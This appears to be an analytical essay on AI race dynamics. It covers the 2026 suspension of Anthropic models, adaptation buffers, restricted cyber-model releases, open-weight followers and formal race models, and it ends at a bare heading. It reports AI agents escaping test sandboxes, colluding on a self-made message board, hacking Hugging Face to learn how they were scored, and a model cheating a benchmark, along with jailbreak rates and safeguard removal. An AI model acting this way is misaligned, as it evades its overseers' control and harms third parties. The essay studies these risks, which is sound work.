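In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, a frontier leader, to stop selling its best models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

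The trigger was Amazon researchers' finding that they could use Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic answered with a marginal-risk argument, saying that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things and that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on sale. It also argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading companies.

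The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to a timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity questions, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the public had been without it for 19 days. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) confirms that the Commerce Department had given permission.

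OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 during that gap, on 26 June. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that its strongest version scored 88.8 percent on a test of complex programming tasks, slightly above Mythos 5's 88 percent. On a cybersecurity test, OpenAI said that it nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. OpenAI had therefore soon caught up in programming, but it was still more than two months behind in hacking, the skill that had worried the government.

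OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.6 in response to the order, because two weeks is far too short to develop such a model. It also did not fill the gap immediately. The government required a preview of GPT-5.6's capabilities before its wider release in July, so in this case it intervened against one leader and also scrutinized that leader's main rival more closely.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much business. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. But most customers were paying for models that the order did not affect. In July, Fable 5 accounted for only 8 percent of spending on Anthropic's models, while the older and cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent, according to billing data from about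 70,000 companies.

OpenAI did gain ground on Anthropic in business spending that summer (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*). GPT-5.6's launch and Fable's price could explain the gain even if the suspension had no effect.

The order stopped sales but did not forbid Anthropic from training new models, although the ban on foreign employees may have slowed its research. It also lasted less than a third of Meta's two-month lag. A proper test of the replacement argument would require a leader with a capability that nobody else had to stop training for longer than its lead. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did that in these cases.

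## What the months before followers catch up are worth

The replacement argument holds only if nobody uses the months before rivals catch up. Software companies, hospitals and governments could use that time to prepare for a dangerous capability before criminals get it, and safety researchers could use it to learn to control stronger models before anyone builds them. A leader can give defenders time by restricting who may use a finished model, but safety researchers gain time only if the leader delays the next model.

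### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should treat the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer in which to prepare.

Toner argues from the fact that matching any fixed level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year. A government that wanted to keep a given hacking skill away from criminals permanently would have to watch more and more computers, and would succeed less and less. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed ever less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Delaying the spread for a while is more realistic. Bernardi, Mukobi and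 colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), adding that limits on the spread of AI also block its beneficial uses.

Developers can lengthen the buffer before a capability becomes widely available by keeping new models private for some months. Researchers can lengthen it by spotting a capability before it fully arrives, for example by measuring how much current models help amateurs with biology. Much of the preparation needs no AI. Toner, who claims no expertise in hacking or biology, suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

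### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The idea got its first large test in hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Cloudflare and Cisco, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

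According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers partly credit their own improved methods for steering models and filtering out false alarms. In *The zero-days are numbered*, they wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

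Repairs went much more slowly than discoveries. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and agreed on 62 percent, which suggests that nearly 3,900 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Most reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Companies that repaired their own code did better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model that any business could buy.

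The value of a buffer therefore depends on the speed of repair as well as on its length. If defenders know of F flaws and repair r of them a month, then after a buffer of B months

F − rB

flaws are still open. Take an invented case with 4,000 flaws, 300 repairs a month and a buffer of five months, which leaves 2,500 open. Doubling the buffer would cut that to 1,000, and so would doubling the speed of repair. No leader can simply decide to be ten months ahead, so faster repair is probably the easier goal.

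On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards.

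Mythos Preview may have been less exceptional than the secrecy around it implied. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. If so, restricting access to Mythos Preview delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped, but customers of other AI companies could have started repairs without an invitation to use it.

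### Open-weight models catch up

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported nine days later that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2's safeguards were to get around.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, was a bigger step. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work and give access only to selected security partners in the meantime. The weights came out at the end of August, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and less than three months after Anthropic had predicted another 6 to 12 months.

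Z.ai also wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the new model's hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". According to the page, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training. Toner had warned that a buffer could be too short if someone found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 comes close to that case, since anyone could already download GLM-5.2.

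Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need strong tools, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. This is a reasonable objection to restricted access, given how many organisations Project Glasswing left out. But users can alter a downloaded model, so the protection from Z.ai's two-week delay lasted only those two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

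*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in tests and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor, put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, but other results place it somewhat lower. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, a record for an open model but still short of the leading models. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag in hacking also suggests a gap.

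An open model can do harm without matching the leader. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and users remain vulnerable until they receive the update. Security specialists call this period the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project against Firefox cost over $100,000. The model failed against Chrome after similar spending, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

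Anthropic had already found the same skill in Mythos Preview, but now anyone can run a model that has it without a company's permission. The skill also means that the many fixes released during the buffer gave attackers many hints, and a fix that takes weeks to reach users may help attackers before it helps users. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues fear may still be too slow.

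### Whether defenders used the time

The table counts days from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model for about six weeks by then.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 organisations get access to Mythos Preview |
| 22 May | 45 | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by partners; 75 of 530 reported open-source flaws patched |
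| 2 June | 56 | Access for about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Public release of Fable 5, with safeguards |
| 16 June | 70 | Open weights of GLM-5.2 |
| Late August | about 143 | Open weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September | from 147 | Start of a rise in AI-assisted attacks seen in Britain |
| 26 October | 202 | Last of the six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 could attack |
| 1 December | 238 | News that two newer models have solved Britain's hardest hacking test |

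Large software makers used the time. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, made public each month. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. The count reached 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, but that interest is also a response to the warning. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched over a thousand flaws in one month that autumn.

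One round of repairs wasn't enough even for the best-prepared defenders. In November, seven months after Mozilla's large cleanup, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Each stronger model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, so defenders need access to each new one.

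Smaller organisations seem to have done much less. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had urged everyone to get ready for a wave of updates. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, at the start of November, officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, though the agency did not blame any one model.

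The attacks were mostly unsophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agency says AI now finds weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces in minutes. Defenders could have fixed these without Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had already warned in April that attackers would increasingly target known flaws that nobody had patched.

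Defenders used these months well where a few skilled companies controlled the software, but poorly where thousands of ordinary organisations had to act. Toner's first suggestion, a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, would have addressed the second problem. The number of attacks prevented by the early repairs is unknown, but the months almost certainly had some value, because over 10,000 serious flaws were found before GLM-5.3 existed.

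Whether Anthropic deserves credit for these months of warning depends on what would have happened without Mythos Preview. If a leader creates a danger a year early and then gives everyone five months' warning, the world has less time to prepare than it would have had. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, with a similarly large jump in hacking ability, so the danger would probably have arrived at about the same time without Mythos Preview.

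Another buffer period has already begun. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two leading models have solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, and that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. One of the two, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. If open models follow five to seven months behind, they will match it between February and April 2027.

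### Time to align stronger models

Toner does not extend the argument to loss of control. People have long experience of adapting when technology puts powerful tools in the wrong hands, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend, also need time before stronger models are trained, not just before they are released. Anthropic could go on training stronger models while it kept Mythos Preview from the public, so the restriction did little to help these researchers keep up.

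Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because researchers can learn so much from today's models. These models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so researchers can study such failures directly and test ways to prevent them. The models of 2023 could do little of this, and Amodei compares studying alignment with them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A slowdown then "made little sense", in Amodei's view, because nobody had a good answer for how to use the time.

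This argument is more convincing for alignment than for other safety work. In 2023, governments could have written rules, companies could have improved the security of their weights, and hospitals could have replaced outdated software, all without a stronger model to study. Amodei now lists public deliberation among the uses of extra time, and that could have started earlier too.

It is still fair to ask Amodei's question of any pause, including the ones Amodei supports. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause cut the risk far more when the leader moved its compute to safety research than when it used the compute to serve customers. Most of the benefit came from the research rather than the delay. During a pause, chips also accumulate and followers get closer, so a later pause would be shorter. A company that announces a pause before planning it could therefore end up worse off.

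Project Glasswing's repairs fell far behind even though it had known flaws to fix, people responsible for each piece of software, and a count of repairs that showed where the work was getting stuck. Alignment researchers don't even have a complete list of the ways a model can misbehave, and a remedy that works on today's model may fail on a stronger one. A useful plan would at least list the failures to investigate, set aside compute for the work, and specify in advance which results would justify continuing. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and check training methods as well as finished models. They could report whether a company was using its time as promised, but their reports would not replace the research itself.

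Short leads are also a problem. The whole United States could probably stop for 7 to 12 months before China caught up, and one American company for less than three months. No leader could stop alone for a year or two and keep its lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants companies and governments to slow down together.

### When to spend a lead

An adaptation buffer begins when a capability appears and ends when followers have it, whether or not anyone has prepared, so a company can't save it for later. The best time to act against misuse is therefore as soon as the capability appears, or earlier if researchers can see it coming.

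A leader can choose when to use its lead for alignment research. It had more time in 2023, when the first open model to match GPT-4 took about 14 months to arrive, but researchers could learn the least from models then. A leader that waits can study more revealing models, but followers are closer behind and there is more danger if something goes wrong.

A simple comparison makes the choice clearer. Let v be the value of one month of safety research and B the number of months the leader can stop. Stopping now is worth v₁B₁ and stopping later v₂B₂, so waiting pays if

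v₂/v₁ > B₁/B₂

In Gan's simulation, a leader racing at full speed starts with a catch-up time of 12 months, which falls to 9.9 at its lowest. Waiting until that point is worthwhile if a month of research has by then become more than 12/9.9, or about 1.2, times as valuable. That increase is easily reached if models are becoming better subjects of study as fast as Amodei believes.

But the leader might never stop later as planned. It could have an accident first, have its model stolen, or give in to investors. It might also miss the right moment, since tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the leader has only an 80 percent chance of getting there safely and still stopping, research must become about 1.5 times as valuable to justify the wait. At 50 percent, it must become 2.4 times as valuable.

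In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's fear, and it rests partly on extrapolating from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If it is roughly right, the critical period starts between March and September 2027, which leaves a leader little time to wait. Models are already useful to study, so a leader would gain little by saving its whole lead until then. It could start now on work that takes months to set up, such as bringing in outside evaluators and protecting its weights, and keep the option of stopping completely at the first model whose behaviour its researchers can't explain.

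## Whether followers' own models are less dangerous

A developer that stays behind can't give anyone months to prepare, because somebody else reaches each capability first. Its own models may still be less dangerous than the leader's, since they are weaker and the leader has already run into the unpleasant surprises. The evidence from 2026 supports this, for now, for accidents inside AI labs, but suggests the opposite for misuse, mostly because so many followers publish their weights.

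### Danger on arrival and danger from spread

Some dangers begin as soon as a capability exists. If a model can break out of its developer's computers, it can do so the first time the staff run it, before any customer uses it. The leader is the first developer to face such dangers, and for some months the only one.

Other dangers grow with the number of people who hold a capability. Suppose that each holder of a strong hacking model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year, independently of the others. If q is that chance and N is the number of holders, the chance of at least one disaster is

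1 − (1 − q)^N

This comes to 0.05 percent for 50 vetted organisations and 63 percent for 100,000 people who have downloaded the weights, although the model is equally capable in both invented cases.

A follower that publishes its weights moves the world from the small figure towards the large one and can't undo it. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer. Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.2, because other people had copies on their own machines. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes UK AISI, which calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

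### Two ways to count a follower's risk

Formal models of the race disagree about whether a follower's models add any risk at all. Fudenberg and Koh let the monthly hazard depend only on D, the distance between the most capable model and a safety threshold X that rises at a steady pace whatever the firms do:

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

λ = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is above zero, and λ = 0 otherwise

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities, λ₀ is a jump in risk at the threshold, and φ grows with the distance beyond it. A leader that pauses stays dangerous until the threshold reaches its capability level. Gan instead gives each developer its own hazard and adds the two.

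In an invented case, λ₀ is 1 percent a month and each unit of distance adds half a percentage point. The leader is two units above the threshold and the follower is one unit above it.

| Developers with models above the threshold | Hazard if only the frontier counts | Hazard if every developer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Leader only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Follower only | 1.5% | 1.5% |

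If only the frontier model counts toward the hazard, the follower adds nothing, and a company worried about its own models can make them harmless by staying second. But removing the leader would then lower the hazard only from 2.0 points to 1.5, because the follower's model would still be there. If every developer's models count, the follower adds 1.5 points and the leader adds 2.0.

The models also differ in how they treat safety knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the rising threshold protects everyone equally, while in Gan's the follower learns only half as fast as the leader. In a flat-out race, Gan's follower still causes only 13 of the 80 percentage points of global risk, because most of the danger lies in the last few months of the takeoff and the leader usually finishes before the follower gets that far. When the leader slows down, the follower has time to reach that stage. In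 one run where the leader puts only 2.5 percent of its compute into capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 57 percent, with the follower causing 33 points and the leader 24.

Gan's assumptions also imply a rough test of when a follower is safer than the leader was at the same level of capability. Suppose both start the takeoff with no safety knowledge, the leader reaches some level after t months, and the follower reaches it L months later while learning about safety at a share s of the leader's rate. The follower then arrives with more knowledge than the leader had if

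s > t/(t + L)

At the end of an 18-month takeoff, a follower six months behind is safer than the leader was at the same level only if it learns at more than 75 percent of the leader's rate. At Gan's 50 percent, its hazard is about 1.7 times the leader's. Early in the takeoff, the same follower is safer because the extra six months outweigh its slower learning. The threshold at the end of the takeoff is 90 percent for a follower two months behind and 60 percent for one a year behind. By this measure, fast followers have the hardest time being safer than leaders, because they have little extra time to learn.

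The right way to count the risk depends on the kind of accident. The frontier is what matters if defenders with the strongest models could contain a weaker system that had gone wrong. But if a single escape from any lab could do lasting damage, a second lab adds a second chance of it. The incidents of 2026 look more like separate accidents, since agents from several companies got out of their test environments for separate reasons. Neither way of counting covers misuse that comes from a model spreading, where the risk a follower adds depends on how many people get its model.

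### What a follower can know in advance

A follower can test for dangers that have already occurred, which the leader had to imagine in advance. It can also use safeguards that others have designed and published, and avoid training methods that went badly for other developers. Moving up to a stronger model should therefore be less dangerous for a follower than it was for the leader. Gan assumes the same hazard for both at each level of capability, which probably overstates the danger from followers.

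But a follower builds a different model from different data, so the leader's experience is a much better guide to which skills to expect than to when they will appear in the follower's own training. Z.ai found that GLM-5.3's hacking skill grew faster than the company expected, even though Mythos Preview had shown four months earlier that such skill was coming.

Precedent also helps a company only if it acts on it, and the tests of followers' models in 2026 suggest that many followers have not copied even well-known safeguards.

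### Safeguards on followers' models

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the riskiest.

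CAISI judged GLM-5.2 slightly more favorably. It found that the model would help write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. However, GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had examined, and harder to hijack with instructions slipped into the material an agent reads. Followers therefore differ a good deal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards hardly interfered with tests on open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro.

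Capability scores alone can mislead about how dangerous a model is. UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the versions on sale have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model. That help is limited, because Kimi K3 lacked the ability to finish some of the exploits.

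Safeguards inside an open-weight model also matter less as the model improves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 project, compares what a model will do with its safeguards intact to what it can do after someone removes them. Across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with size. Refusals leave a model's dangerous skills in its weights, where anyone who removes the safeguards can use them. Small models have few such skills, so removing their safeguards exposes less.

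These comparisons set Chinese open-weight models against American closed ones, so they can't separate the effect of following from the effect of publishing weights. A closed follower such as Meta can filter requests, ban customers and withdraw a model, just as a leader can. Most of the difference in misuse risk probably comes from publishing weights, because any company that does so loses those options. But followers are the ones who publish, and they have more reason to, since free weights attract users who would otherwise pay for a better model.

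### Moonshot trims a model's hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried a safeguard that doesn't depend on refusals by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

During that post-training, the model had steadily improved at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning problems. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with both left in, a kind of comparison developers rarely make public.

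The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. A model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choice. The scores are from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column converts them into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

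| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 |

The cuts more than halved the odds, but the released model's odds are still over eight times those of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched three months earlier. The extra training added 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10. Most of the skill seems to come from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

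A model that lacks a dangerous skill is still safer than one that has the skill but refuses to use it, because a refusal can be switched off. Anyone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model, which takes data, computing power and some expertise. A well-funded group could probably do this, but a casual criminal would more likely download DeepSeek's model, which already scores higher.

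Moonshot justified the release by its position in the race. It doesn't want open weights to raise the overall limit of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this, because the comparison rests on Moonshot's own test. Like every marginal-risk rule, Moonshot's also has the weakness that it allows more dangerous hacking ability each time a leader releases a stronger model. If other followers adopted the rule, defenders could count on only three months between a leader's release and open weights of nearly the same strength. They had almost five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which was too short for many organisations.

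### The attack on Hugging Face

Refusals and filtered training data are meant to stop people from misusing a model. They would have done little about the most serious accident of 2026, which happened inside a leading company with a model no customer had used.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents got out of their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could really do.

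OpenAI later allowed an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that an error had made impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

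Much of the trouble came from impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that the research model's attempts to probe the test environment had become more frequent during one of its training runs, and that the training had then rewarded them.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The dates below come from its blog post and OpenAI's technical report.

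| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed some of it, but the security leaders did not grasp its importance |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the alert to the hacking test and let the test go on |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared server they had taken over | Took the server offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July |
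| 8 July | Found new holes and started a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Took control of a research cluster | Noticed, and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of this. A regulator that examined only models about to be released would have missed it, and so would anyone who judged OpenAI by the safeguards on its products. Those safeguards weren't running, though OpenAI thinks they would have flagged the activity.

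The agents' behaviour was more surprising than their skill. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued the day after the disclosure that benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to models capable of such an attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes expecting a few stray notes between agents but finding large teams working together on ambitious ways to cheat. Developers can use tests to track and anticipate skills, but a new kind of misbehaviour is harder to test for until somebody has seen it. This is the best reason to think that leading carries its own danger.

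### Whether followers will repeat it

Followers now know, as OpenAI did not in May, that agents can turn a shared server into a message board, that impossible tasks push agents towards cheating, and that a model under test may need as much watching as one on sale. Some of the remedies are easy, such as removing broken tasks and keeping agents off shared servers. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

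Followers have at least begun to take misuse more seriously, as Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's cuts show. Neither step deals with agents that misbehave inside the developer's own systems.

Kimi K3 had meanwhile shown a milder form of the same behaviour. In August, Frontier Security revealed that the model had found the answers to a hacking test online instead of working them out. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) lists this as an escape that caused no direct harm. "Escape" is a strong word, because the testers had left the model access to the code-sharing site GitHub. In *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, Paganini puts much of the blame on the testers and passes on their advice to block all network access by default.

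OpenAI's agents had to find several unknown flaws to get out, while Kimi K3 only had to use an open connection. Both cheated when they could. The follower's model was less dangerous because it was less capable, and there is no sign that it was better behaved. Its successor is far better at writing exploits. The episode is little evidence of whether Moonshot has learned from OpenAI, since outsiders ran the test and OpenAI's full report came out only later that month.

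OpenAI had the logs and the staff, and had already shut down one message board, yet its agents built another within days of the tests resuming. In September it halted training again after more unexpected behaviour. A follower that has only read the reports is in a weaker position than OpenAI, and the reports are incomplete, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, citing intellectual property.

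Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Models seem to develop the habit of cheating during reinforcement learning, which followers now use much more than before. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task. If a follower copies the leader's training methods, its models may develop the same habits along with the skills, unless it also copies the expensive monitoring.

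OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to be capable of such an attack soon. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, they will match July's agents around January or February 2027. Anyone with enough computers could then run hundreds of copies together without monitoring, so a similar attack could start outside an AI lab.

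## How the gap between rivals affects their caution

Even a company that has read every report on the Hugging Face attack may skip precautions if it thinks they will make it lose the race. That temptation depends partly on how close its rivals are. In the best-known model of the problem, the danger is greatest when two rivals are level and disappears when one is far enough ahead. A fast follower could therefore add to overall risk even if its own models never hurt anyone, because it pressures the leader to rush.

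### A model of cutting corners

The model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

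c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI matters. It works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, while an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

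Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. The leader would like to be completely safe, but that would give it a score of −0.1, and the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to the follower and losing is worth only 0.5, so it would cut corners.

The leader therefore has to lower its safety level until the follower no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.6. The follower would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and winning would be worth at most 0.3. It also gets 0.3, half of 0.6, by losing. The leader wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

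In general, a follower that trails by a gap Δ has to choose a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's. Winning is then worth s − Δ at most and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the follower holds back as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

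| Capability gap | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

In these examples, the follower never builds anything dangerous, so the risk from its own models is zero. But its presence causes all of the danger, because a leader without a rival would choose complete safety. The gap in the table is a difference in capability, so it can't be read as a number of months.

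### More teams, more hostility and more information

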